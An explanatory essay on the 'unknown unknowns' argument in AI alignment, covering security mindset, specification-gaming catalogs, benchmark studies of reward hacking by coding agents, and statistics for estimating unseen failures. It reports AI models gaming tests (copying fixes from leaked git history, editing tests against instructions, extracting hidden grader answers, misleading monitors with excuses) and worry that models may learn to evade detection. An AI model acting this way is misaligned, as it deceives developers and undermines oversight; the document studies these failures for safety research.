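# Unknown unknowns and the case for aligning AI against every possible loophole

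## The argument and its terms

The unknown-unknowns argument belongs to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend. It starts from the claim that nobody can list in advance every way an advanced AI system might go wrong. Some alignment researchers conclude that a design must hold up against unlisted failures as well as listed ones. They therefore judge proposals by the worst-case standard, under which a proposal fails if any loophole exists, however rare or odd. A loophole (or exploit) is a course of action that satisfies the stated objective, or passes the safeguards, while defeating what the designers wanted. Much of this reasoning comes from computer security, and its proponents mostly have in mind systems more capable than people.

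### A coding agent and its tests

A coding agent is a program, built on a language model, that edits software on its own. Developers often train coding agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe a typical set-up in *FrogNano*. The agent receives a description of a fault and a copy of the project's code. Some of the tests fail on the faulty code and pass once the reference repair is in place, while the project's older tests check that nothing else has broken. An attempt succeeds when every test passes. The designers want the program repaired, but they can only measure whether it passes the tests.

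Exploiting that gap by using a loophole to score well on the stated objective is called specification gaming or, in reinforcement learning, reward hacking. Some ways of doing this are easy to foresee. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark (a standard set of problems) built to catch such cheating, includes two: the agent can write a program that merely returns the expected answers, or it can edit the test files so that they always pass. A designer can foresee both tricks with a little thought and guard against them, for instance by hiding the tests from the agent, as Kim and colleagues do.

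The project's own history is easier to overlook. Programmers track versions with a tool called git, which stores each change as a "commit". To make a task, benchmark builders take a real project and restore its files to how they were before someone repaired a fault. If they leave the later commits in the history, the agent can still find the repair there. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) reports a run in which the model Sonnet 4.6, working on a fault in the web framework Django, searched the history, found the commit with the repair, noticed that the current code lacked it, and wrote the identical patch, including the explanatory comments. The tests can't distinguish that patch from one the agent worked out for itself. This was an evaluation, where passing earns a score rather than a training reward, but the loophole is the same in training.

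Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* recounts that after the AI company's engineers cleaned the local history, the agent tried to download a fresh copy of Django from the public site GitHub and search that copy's history instead. The Qwen Team, which trains the Qwen language models, had also removed later commits, and had cut network access for tasks that did not need it. Its report, *The Verification Horizon* (2026), still warns that as agents improve, they may discover shortcuts that people find hard to anticipate. The team therefore adds newly observed tricks to its list of forbidden patterns after each interval of training.

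### What counts as unknown

Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, made the vocabulary famous at a news briefing on 12 February 2002. He distinguished the things we know we do not know from "the ones we don't know we don't know" (quoted in *An Introduction to Inductive Statistical Inference*, 2018). When the terms are applied to failures, a known unknown is a failure that the designers have listed but whose probability is uncertain. For example, they know that the agent may edit the tests but not how often it will try. An unknown unknown is a way of failing that is missing from the list. *Mining for Unknown Unknowns* (Sinclair-Desgagné, 2023) similarly defines the term as a relevant future contingency that lacks a description beforehand.

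The difference matters because the usual tools of risk analysis work only on failures that someone has listed. An analyst can estimate the probability of a listed failure, multiply it by the cost and compare the result with the price of a precaution. International standards define risk in terms of a known event whose occurrence or consequences are uncertain, and *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) observes that this covers only part of the uncertainty an engineer faces. *An ontological investigation of unimaginable events* (2018) defines such events as those a decision-maker cannot take into account at all, which is worse than being unable to put a number on them. Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, argue that machine learning as a field largely overlooks robustness to a future that is unknown in this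 qualitative sense.

One team can list a failure that another team has missed. The white paper on certified systems uses the term "unknown knowns" for knowledge that people once had and then forgot or ignored. *Prediction in Cyber Security* (2018) distinguishes between what an analyst does not currently know, what nobody can find out in practice, and what nobody could find out even in principle. A team can learn about a loophole that others already know by reading more widely or hiring a reviewer who knows about it. If nobody has thought of the loophole, no reviewer can point it out, though someone may still stumble on it by experiment.

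It also matters whether designers have missed a whole kind of failure or only one instance of a kind they had foreseen. The history leak is a clear case of a missed instance. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) reports that the code that built its test environments removed later commits from Python projects but left them in those in other languages. Somebody had evidently foreseen that agents could read the fix in later commits, but had blocked this only for Python. After a full clean-up, none of the eight models compared scored higher than before, and Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 percentage points.

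Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, an article in an online encyclopedia with many entries on alignment, gives an example of a kind of failure that a builder missed. The builder guards a dangerous action with a password and proves mathematically that the program answers only "Yep" or "Nope", and never "Yep" to a wrong password. An attacker then measures how long each "Nope" takes. The program compares the guess with the true password one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch, so it takes slightly longer to reject a guess with the right first character. The attacker repeats the measurement to recover the password character by character. The proof was sound, but it didn't cover how long the program takes to answer. The builder didn't foresee this kind of failure, though cryptographers know timing attacks well. The unknown-unknowns argument is most demanding about kinds of failure that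 no profession has yet encountered.

### Worst case and average case

Suppose that $X$ is the set of everything a system could do, and $B$ the part of $X$ that consists of loopholes. Average-case reliability asks how often the system lands in $B$ under ordinary conditions. If $D$ describes how often each option comes up, the requirement is

$$P_{x \sim D}(x \in B) \le \varepsilon$$

for some small tolerance $\varepsilon$. The worst-case standard requires $B$ to be empty.

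A leaky benchmark may be only moderately bad by the average-case measure. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) examined the public environments of SWE-Bench-Pro, a later coding benchmark that also left future commits in place. The model Opus 4.6 opened the commit containing the repair in 4.67% of the tasks, and its success rate fell from 57.45% to 50.58% once the future commits were removed. The success rates of some other models hardly changed. Under the worst-case standard, the environment fails even if no model opens that commit, because a model could.

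The two measures can differ by much more than that. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on alignment for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives an extreme example in MIRI's 2017 fictional dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*. A program that accepts one kilobyte of input has roughly $10^{2400}$ possible inputs. If $10^{100}$ of them make it misbehave, that is one input in $10^{2300}$, and a billion random inputs per second would not hit one before the end of the universe. An intelligent attacker who understands the program may still find one, so the program is insecure even though it is almost perfectly reliable on average. Yudkowsky adds that the danger comes from something selecting for the odd inputs, whether or not it is hostile.

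Arbital states the contrast in logical terms. A bridge builder has to find one design that stands, while a security engineer has to find one that withstands every attack within the opponents' reach. The added "every" makes success harder to achieve. It also makes success harder to recognise, since a design that has survived all attacks so far may fail against the next.

Some researchers use the worst-case standard without being sure that anyone can meet it. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, looks for training methods that would work in every case he can imagine, but he concedes in *My research methodology* that this is a much higher bar and may be impossible. The standard appeals to him partly because a method developed against a very wide range of failures has a good chance of working even though nobody knows what future AI will look like. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, by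 Buck Shlegeris, lists several distinct reasons for assuming the worst. Shlegeris bases the choice of standard on whether something is optimizing against the designers. If something is, they need to ask whether any bad option exists, and otherwise how common bad options are.

### Security mindset

The habit of thought behind the stricter standard is called security mindset. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier describes it as thinking about how things can be made to fail, whereas ordinary engineering involves thinking about how they can be made to work. Yudkowsky's dialogue applies the idea to alignment and divides it into two parts. The easier part, which he calls "ordinary paranoia", is imagining attacks, including clever ones, and blocking each in turn. The deeper part is finding the assumptions a system's safety depends on and redesigning the system to need fewer of them.

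Yudkowsky's main example is a file of passwords. An ordinary paranoid programmer foresees that an attacker might read the file and hides it in a protected part of the disk. If that seems too weak, the programmer encrypts the file and hides the key somewhere else. But the computer can still reconstruct every password, so an attacker may be able to trick it into doing so. The better solution is to store only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that the computer cannot feasibly turn back into the original. To check a login, the computer scrambles the guess and compares it with the stored hash. Someone who steals the file still cannot log in with its contents. The designer doesn't need to list the ways of reading the disk, because the system no longer depends on keeping the file secret. Yudkowsky would still protect the file as a second line of defence.

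Yudkowsky draws a similar lesson for AI systems that might improve themselves too quickly for an operator to intervene. He argues that a design that does harm above a certain speed of improvement is the wrong design, whatever the true speed turns out to be. He suggests that the system measure its own improvement and halt after a set amount until a programmer has checked it. He also prefers a list of approved methods to a list of forbidden ones, because an approved list rules out unforeseen capabilities by default.

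In the running example, ordinary paranoia would scan the agent's commands for attempts to read later commits. Removing the assumption would mean giving the agent bare files with no history and no network, so that it would not matter which commands it tried. This would still assume that the model had not already seen the fix in its training data. Yudkowsky expects such gaps. In his dialogue, people with security mindset sometimes fail to build secure systems, and people without it always fail once the system is complex.

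Arbital takes the same attitude to failures that seem too exotic to matter. If a space probe's software would crash when seven planets lined up, NASA's engineers would fix it without asking whether that would ever happen, because such a crash shows that the design is wrong. The corresponding check for AI, the "Omni Test", is whether the system would hurt people if it knew everything and could do anything. A system that fails the test is safe only while it lacks the means to do harm, and its designers must guess which means it lacks.

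### The argument in five premises

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, has briefly stated the argument twice. In one statement he holds that a solution that is not robust, and so breaks at the first surprise, is certain to fail in practice, because a new domain always contains unknown unknowns. He suggests that their existence may be the thing to be most confident about in artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's). He adds that a robust solution is not guaranteed to work. When a critic says that a plan fails in some odd case, Wentworth takes the useful point to be that the plan is weak against a broad class of failures that includes the odd case, so replying that this particular case is unlikely does not answer the criticism.

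His other statement comes in a list of reasons why software engineers reason about worst cases. He says that doing so forces them to consider all the possible failure modes and rule out any unknown unknowns, and he thinks this reason carries over to alignment fairly directly. This sounds stronger than the caveat allows, since nobody can individually consider failures that nobody has thought of. It makes better sense as a remark about the word "any", since a design with no loopholes at all also has none that people failed to list.

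Written out in full, the argument has five premises.

1. The list of failures is incomplete. However careful the designers are, some ways of failing will be missing from it.
2. Search finds what the list omits. Under optimization pressure, meaning a hard search for options that score highly on some measure, a system reaches loopholes that chance would almost never hit.
3. Capability gains open options that nobody has tested. A system that knows more or can do more has a wider range of actions to consider, and earlier tests did not cover the new ones.
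4. The first serious failure may be irreversible. The designers would then have no opportunity to add it to the list and try again.
5. Only a design that does not depend on the list covers what the list omits.

Each premise rules out a different objection. If the list of loopholes were complete, ordinary paranoia would be enough. Without search, an unlisted loophole would matter only when it arose by chance, and average-case reliability would be a reasonable target. If capabilities stood still, enough testing might eventually uncover every surprise. The premise about irreversible failure separates advanced AI from the coding benchmarks, whose builders found the leaked commits, deleted them and ran the models again. Arbital compares aligning advanced AI to launching a space probe that has to work the first time.

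Premise 5 moves from the diagnosis to a requirement for the kind of design that could cover unlisted failures. It does not establish that anyone can build such a design, or that the design would meet the worst-case standard. For example, a password system that stores hashes does not depend on a list of ways to read the disk, but it may have other loopholes, and the standard would reject it for any one of them. Defenders of the argument often leave unstated the further step needed to get from "does not depend on the list" to "has no loophole at all." Critics also object that an appeal to failures nobody can name is impossible to falsify.

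## What catalogs of specification gaming show about missed exploits

Premise 1 holds that any list of possible failures that designers draw up will be incomplete. The most direct evidence for it comes from catalogs of specification gaming, which collect dozens of loopholes that capable people overlooked. The catalogs establish that people miss loopholes, but they are much weaker evidence of how often this happens, because of how their compilers gathered the cases.

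### Two collections

Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind keep a master list of specification gaming examples. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) put the count at around 60, some from older lists and some sent in by other researchers. In one example, the designers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and the reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. Lifting one block onto another is difficult, and the agent earned its reward by flipping the red block over instead.

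A later copy of the spreadsheet, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62 entries, each with a short description, the people involved and a source. The earliest is about Eurisko, a program of the early 1980s that won a fleet-building competition two years running by exploiting the rules, for instance by spending its trillion credits on a very large number of stationary, defenceless ships. Most of the sources are papers or developers' own write-ups, but some are weaker. The story of a Roomba that learned to drive backwards, because it had no bumper sensors at the back, comes from a tweet. A forum comment is the only source for an image classifier that inferred the right labels from timing differences in reading the hard drive, much like the password attack in Arbital's example.

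The other large collection covers digital evolution, in which a computer copies candidate programs or simulated creatures with small random changes and keeps the better ones. The experimenter usually defines "better" by writing a scoring rule called a "fitness function". For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) asked for anecdotes on the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 "greatest hits". The people who ran the experiments supplied the accounts and became co-authors. Of the 62 entries on the DeepMind list, 14 credit this collection.

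Two of the four groups in the 2018 collection concern exploits: fitness functions that failed to capture what the experimenter wanted, and bugs that evolution uncovered. The other two contain welcome surprises and resemblances to biology. In one welcome surprise, researchers asked for the fastest gait in which a six-legged robot never put a foot on the ground. They expected no solution, but the robot flipped over and walked on its elbows. Whether a result like that is a loophole depends on what the researchers wanted. Krakovna and colleagues concede that there is no objective way to separate undesirable tricks from desirable new solutions, so the number of entries depends partly on judgement.

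### What the designers had assumed

GenProg repairs faulty programs by digital evolution. It makes many altered copies of a program and lets those that pass the most tests leave the most offspring. As Lehman and colleagues recount, researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a sorting program, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, since an empty list has nothing out of order. The researchers had assumed that only a program that sorts would pass, but their tests did not check that the output contained the numbers from the input. In another experiment, the score measured how closely a program's output matched a set of answer files. One candidate deleted the files, after which it and all its competitors received perfect scores. The experimenters had assumed that a program under test would leave the answer files alone.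 Both kinds of failure were already familiar. Software testers know that weak tests pass bad programs, and operating systems have file permissions because programs can delete things they shouldn't.

In a 1997 experiment, Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft as they landed on a carrier. A good score required low stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. He expected the search to take many generations, but it produced nearly perfect solutions almost at once, which made him suspicious. Some of the evolved controllers applied a force too large to fit in the computer's memory, so the number rolled over to zero and the simulator recorded a landing with no stress. Programmers know this fault well and call it an overflow, but Feldt had in effect assumed that the force calculation would hold for any input.

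A team at the University of Freiburg used digital evolution to train an agent to score as many points as possible in the Atari game Q\*bert, assuming that a high score would mean good play. The agent exploited two bugs, one of which people had found before. In the known exploit, it lured an enemy into jumping off the platform with it and collected the points for the kill without losing a life, so it could repeat this indefinitely. In the other, it made a particular sequence of moves on the first level, after which the game failed to advance, the platforms blinked and the score rose rapidly. This raised the best known score from around 24,000 to nearly a million. Developers of the original game, who had worked on a different version, had not heard of this bug after decades of play. Still, any game programmer would recognise the broader kind of failure, a fault in a game's code that gives away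 points.

Charles Ofria fixed one exploit in an experiment, and a second one evolved. He wanted to prevent mutations that made digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, replicate faster. He paused the system after each mutation, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and deleted any mutant that was faster than its parent. Replication rates held steady for a while and then rose. Ofria had assumed that organisms would behave the same way in the test as outside it, but the test always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to recognise them and stop replicating there. He then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. The organisms evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their replication only some of the time, so some of them passed the test. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking replication rates along each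 line of descent and removing any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors. Lehman and colleagues compare the first exploit to playing dead in front of a predator, a behaviour biologists already knew.

All of these are missed instances of kinds of failure that some profession already knew. A better candidate for a new kind is a circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved to distinguish two frequencies. When he disabled parts that had no connection to the main circuit, it performed worse, because it had come to depend on subtle electromagnetic coupling between them. Lehman and colleagues say a human designer would not have considered this, but engineers know that neighbouring components can interfere with each other, so even this case is arguable. Lehman and colleagues also warn about hindsight bias, the tendency to overrate how predictable a past event was. This bias can affect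 any attempt to sort old exploits into known and unknown kinds, since almost anything resembles something familiar once someone has explained it. With that reservation, the catalogs firmly support the modest form of premise 1, that competent designers leave instances off their lists, but they give little support to the claim that unheard-of kinds of failure remain to be discovered.

### From existence to frequency

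One well-documented case is enough to prove that exploits exist. A catalog also shows how varied they are, with entries that involve faults in tests, scoring rules, physics simulators, learned reward models and human judgement. In one, human evaluators watched a robot hand through a camera, and the hand moved between the camera and the object so that it seemed to be grasping the object. The sixty entries have so little in common that no single precaution would have covered them all. The objection that the designer should have closed the loophole is therefore less convincing for the whole catalog than for any one entry.

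Experts also missed exploits. William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms and had a well-vetted model of the forces between them. The search placed every atom at the same point in space. The physicists patched the model, the search broke another physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

These catalogs don't show how often exploits occur. Sixty-two exploits would be alarming among 100 projects and negligible among 100,000, but the spreadsheet doesn't record the number of runs or include projects in which nothing went wrong. Researchers whose program did what they expected had no anecdote to send to a mailing list, and the 2018 collection included only the best third of the anecdotes submitted.

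Selective reporting can also hide exploits. Lehman and colleagues say that most surprises of this sort are never published, because researchers regard them as a nuisance, fix the bug and move on. They think a mismatch between the intended and actual selection criterion is probably the most common way digital evolution surprises researchers, but they base this on experience with many experiments rather than a count. The catalogs also omit any exploits that nobody noticed. They may therefore exaggerate or understate the problem, and we can't tell which from the catalogs alone.

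By a rough count, a third of the 62 entries also depend on a bug in a physics simulator, a game or some other test environment. A sceptic can object that agents in the real world will have no simulator bugs to exploit. Krakovna and colleagues answer that the bug is incidental, and that the underlying problem is a false assumption that the designer didn't notice making. Someone who builds a system to optimise traffic might likewise assume that the routing software has no security holes. This is a good argument that exploits exist outside test environments, but it doesn't make the frequency of bugs in hobbyists' physics engines a guide to their frequency in traffic control.

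Most of the exploits did little damage. In one experiment, neural networks were supposed to learn which foods were poisonous, but instead exploited the fact that food and poison always alternated. The researchers randomised the order and the problem disappeared. Other repairs took more than one attempt. Peter Krcah evolved creatures to jump, found that some scored well just by being tall, and changed the score to the height of whichever block had started nearest the ground. The next creatures grew a long pole and toppled over, swinging the foot of the pole into the air. Even then, a repair took only some programming and a fresh run. The entries come from settings where experimenters could watch, stop and start again, so they provide little evidence of how much harm a missed exploit does when there is no second attempt.

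### Measured rates for planted loopholes

Recent studies of coding agents do report how many runs they examined. To interpret their figures, it helps to split the rate into parts. Let $L$ mean that a task contains a loophole, $U$ that the agent uses it, and $R$ that the researchers recognise what happened. Then

$$P(\text{recorded exploit}) = P(L) \times P(U \mid L) \times P(R \mid U).$$

Premise 1 is about $P(L)$ in tasks whose designers tried to leave no loophole. A benchmark with planted loopholes has $P(L) = 1$ by design, so it measures how readily agents cheat when they can, not how often designers leave loopholes by mistake.

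*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the tests of two existing benchmarks so that no program can satisfy both the tests and the written description of the task. One version changes a single expected answer, and the other adds a test that conflicts with an existing one. The agent has instructions to follow the description and to stop and report any flawed test, so every pass counts as cheating. Each version has 349 tasks from SWE-bench, which uses real faults in software projects, and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems.

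OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered answer and 54% of those with conflicting tests, but on only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks with one altered answer. The prompt mattered just as much as the task. On LiveCodeBench tasks with conflicting tests, a stricter prompt reduced GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%. On SWE-bench tasks with conflicting tests, an option to stop and call for a human reduced it from 54% to 9%. Because the rate changes this much with the prompt, it can't be a fixed property of the model, let alone of designers in general.

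The agents did choose their own methods. Some edited the tests despite an explicit instruction not to. In one case, GPT-5 wrote an object that counts as equal to any piece of text, so two contradictory tests both passed. Other programs counted how often a test had called them and changed their answer on the second call. Zhong and colleagues identified these methods by reading transcripts afterwards, so the study is also a small catalog. It also gives a figure for $P(R \mid U)$. Its language-model monitors caught 86–89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench but only 42–65% on the more realistic SWE-bench tasks. One monitor accepted an agent's excuse that its change preserved compatibility with older versions.

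Models exploit loopholes less often when an honest solution exists. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models longer jobs, such as searching a service log or training a small statistical model, and left shortcuts available. In one job, OpenAI's o3 listed a folder's contents, found a file that the grader used internally, and copied the answers from it in two steps, while the honest route takes about eight. Each model attempted 40 separate tasks and 35 chains of linked tasks. The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's architecture and initial training but had much less reinforcement learning, exploited a shortcut in 0.6% of runs.

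Thaman then closed the shortcuts, for example by removing the grader's folder from the agent's environment. The exploit rate fell by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to about 0.8%. The models solved as many tasks as before. This is encouraging for loopholes that the designer knows about, but it is weaker evidence about others, because Thaman detected exploits with fixed rules for a list of six categories. In a manual check of 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs, the rules wrongly flagged three runs and missed no exploits, but Thaman cautions that they may not catch new strategies from future models.

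### Measured rates for missed loopholes

*EvilGenie* contains both planted opportunities to cheat and mistakes that someone else made. Its builders took 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench and deliberately put the test files where agents could read and edit them. On the 145 sound problems, three commercial coding agents rarely hard-coded answers or altered the tests. OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI each did so 0.7% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Code did so 2.1% of the time. These figures depend on a narrow definition. Claude Code also submitted partial solutions on 20.7% of the problems, using rules of thumb that fit many of the tests, but the builders classed those as a different kind of misbehaviour.

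The remaining nine problems had defects that LiveCodeBench's own designers had missed. Their tests rejected valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. Codex cheated on four of the nine, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on two. An automated screen had found seven of the defective problems, and people found the other two only when reviewing the runs. Nine in 154 is 5.8%, a rough estimate of how often a careful benchmark contains this particular mistake. But an unfair test mainly gives an agent a reason to cheat, and here the exposed files made cheating possible. In three further runs, which come closer to the premise, Claude Code wrote an incomplete program that passed even the hidden tests because LiveCodeBench's test cases covered the problem poorly.

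The 2026 revision of *EvilGenie* adds newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. It finds no significant trend in cheating over time across all developers, but a decline among Anthropic's reasoning models. It cannot rule out that the cheating has moved to tasks harder than the ones it tests.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has reported exploits in tasks where it had planted none. In June 2025 it described models such as o3 cheating in increasingly sophisticated ways. Zhong and colleagues relate that one trick fooled the scoring by replacing the function that measured running time. In a later evaluation of GPT-5, which *EvilGenie* cites, METR found reward hacking in 18 of 789 runs (2.3%) on two suites of software and research tasks. This is of the same order as the 4.67% of SWE-Bench-Pro tasks in which Opus 4.6 opened a leaked repair. Each figure covers only the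 loopholes that one model used, and may count the same loophole many times, since 18 exploits might come from a handful of faulty tasks.

In June 2026, loopholes of this sort spoiled METR's estimate of the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time (METR, 2026). The test suite has over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had evaluated with the same software. It calculated the time horizon under three rules.

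| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Discarding the attempts leaves no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR does not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

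METR did not publish the cheating rate as a number, and its definition of cheating is broad. It includes exploiting bugs in the test environment, which designers have missed, and using strategies that the instructions forbid, which designers must have foreseen. In one of the post's two examples, the model put code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In the other, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. In both cases, METR's designers had evidently expected agents to look for such material, since they hid it, but had missed a way of reaching it.

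A later model could have a lower rate even if neither the tasks nor the model had improved. METR takes some reassurance from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because it suggests that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies. R&D World reports that OpenAI also acknowledges cheating and fabricated research results in its own documentation. If such misbehavior became much rarer in future models, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. In the formula, $P(R \mid U)$ could fall while $P(U \mid L)$ stayed the same.

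### What a better catalog would record

To measure how often designers miss exploits, a new catalog would have to track projects selected before anyone knew how they would turn out, including those in which nobody ever found an exploit. A catalog of anecdotes lacks the total number of projects needed to calculate that rate. The new catalog would also need to count separate loopholes as well as runs, so that one leaky folder exploited in a hundred runs did not appear as a hundred oversights.

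Before the first run, each team would write down the failures it expected. A reviewer could then distinguish exploits the team foresaw but failed to block from those it missed, and could ask other specialists whether they had listed anything similar. Only an exploit that matched nobody's list would be a candidate for a new kind of failure. Dated lists would also reduce hindsight bias, since nobody would have to judge afterwards what the designers should have foreseen.

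The entry would need to show how hard anyone had looked for exploits. Ten thousand attempts by a strong model test a project more thoroughly than ten by a weak one. The compilers would record the model, the number of runs, the tools available and the exact instructions, given how much wording alone changed GPT-5's behaviour. They could also estimate $P(R \mid U)$ for that project by planting a few known exploits and counting how many the reviewers caught.

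Last, the catalog would record what each repair required, what harm occurred before it, and whether it survived the next round of search. It would then list Ofria's experiment as one project with two missed exploits and two repairs, of which only the second held. The catalog would still contain only exploits that somebody had found, and any figure for the others would have to come from statistical estimates of how many kinds remain unseen.

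## Estimating failures nobody has seen yet

Statisticians can sometimes estimate how likely an unseen kind of event is without knowing what it will be. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed the basic method while working on the German navy's Enigma ciphers in the Second World War, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts. The method estimates the missing mass, the total probability of all kinds of event not yet observed. If it works for AI failures, designers with an incomplete list of failures can still learn something about the risk posed by those it omits.

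### The Good–Turing estimate

Suppose that a team has logged $n$ exploits, sorted them into kinds, and wants the chance that the next exploit will be of a new kind. Imagine that the next one has already arrived, so the log has $n+1$ entries. If every entry comes independently from the same source, any of them could equally well have come last. The last entry is new exactly when no other entry is of its kind, so the chance of a new kind equals the expected share of entries whose kind appears only once. The team has only the first $n$ entries, but one more would barely change that share. If $f_1$ is the number of kinds seen exactly once, the estimate of the missing mass is

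$$\hat{M}_0 = \frac{f_1}{n}.$$

On average, the estimate $f_1/n$ is slightly too high, by at most $1/n$. If kind $i$ has probability $p_i$, the log lacks it with probability $(1-p_i)^n$, so the expected missing mass is $\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^n$. The expected value of $f_1/n$ is $\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$, which is the same sum with the exponent reduced by one, and so slightly larger.

Suppose 200 logged exploits fall into 40 kinds, 18 of which appear only once. The chance that the next exploit is of a new kind is about 18/200, or 9%. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case expected squared error of the estimate between 0.6080/$n$ and 0.6179/$n$. With 200 exploits, that means a typical error of about 5.5 percentage points in the worst case. The true figure could easily be 4% or 14%, but is unlikely to be 50%.

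The 9% is the chance that the next exploit is new, not the chance that the next run fails. If the 200 exploits came from 10,000 runs, with at most one in each, then 2% of runs contain an exploit and about 0.18% contain a new kind. If they came from 1,000 runs, 1.8% contain a new kind. The team can't calculate the rate of exploits or of new kinds per run without the number of runs, which the catalogs of specification gaming leave out.

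A related formula, the Good–Toulmin estimate, predicts how many new kinds will appear as the log grows. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) describes it as an extrapolation of expected discoveries. If the log grows by a fraction $t$ of its present length, the expected number of new kinds is $f_1t - f_2t^2 + f_3t^3 - \dots$, where $f_2$ is the number of kinds seen twice, and so on. For the next 20 exploits in the example, $t$ is 0.1 and the estimate is about 1.6 to 1.8 new kinds. When $t$ is greater than 1, the later terms can become much larger than the earlier ones, so a log of 200 exploits is a poor basis for predicting the next 2,000.

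All these figures depend on how the team sorts the log. Suppose one agent reads a leaked repair in the local history, and another downloads a fresh copy of the project and reads the repair there. The team could count these as one kind of exploit or two. If it treats every exploit as unique, the estimate is 100%, and if it puts them all under "cheating", the estimate is zero. The team has to choose its categories before it looks at the data, at a level of detail that matters for fixing the exploits.

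Even with sensible categories, the estimate does not show how likely any particular unseen failure is. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) points out that the standard results apply only to the combined probability of everything unseen. The 9% might consist entirely of harmless tricks or include a disastrous one.

The estimate is also least informative when the missing mass is very small. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) reports that no estimator is consistent for every possible distribution. "Consistent" here means roughly that the ratio of the estimate to the true value approaches one as the sample grows. If the true missing mass is one in a million, an estimate of one in a thousand is off by less than a tenth of a percentage point but is a thousand times too high. That error hardly matters for minor exploits, but for a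 catastrophe the difference between those two numbers is most of what a designer wants to know.

### When every test passes

Testers often see no failures, but they can still put an upper limit on the failure rate. If each run fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ clean runs is $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After $n$ clean runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about $3/n$, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

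With 3,000 clean runs, the bound is 0.1%. A system that failed at that rate would fail about 1,000 times in a million uses. The bound covers unlisted failures as well as listed ones, since the calculation uses only the number of runs and the fact that none failed. But testers have to recognise failures when they happen. If they recognise only a fraction $r$ of them, the bound becomes $3/(rn)$. The weakest monitor in ImpossibleBench caught 42% of the cheating on the more realistic tasks. At that detection rate, 3,000 apparently clean runs would give a bound of about 0.24%.

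Aviation engineers met this problem decades ago, because their targets were far stricter. The usual requirement for critical systems in civil aircraft was less than one catastrophic failure in $10^9$ hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how much confidence a perfect test record could give. They used Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with some belief about the failure rate and updates it on the evidence. For an observer who starts with next to no opinion, the chance of surviving a further $t$ hours after $t_0$ hours without a failure is

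$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another 9,000 is 10%. For a 50% chance of another $10^9$ failure-free hours, the observer would need to have already watched $10^9$ of them, or about 114,000 years.

An observer who starts out confident needs less testing, but that confidence has to come from something other than the tests. Littlewood and Strigini considered the track record of the development method as one source. If a method has produced ten successes in ten projects, and the observer began with no opinion of it, the chance that the next project succeeds is 11/12. The remaining one-in-twelve chance of missing the target is far too high for an aircraft. Combining several sources of evidence helped only a little. They concluded that even if engineers built a system this reliable, nobody would know it until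 the system had been used a very great deal.

Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). To have only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, a system needs a mean time to failure of about $10^{10}$ hours. Observing a single failure would take over a million years when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies.

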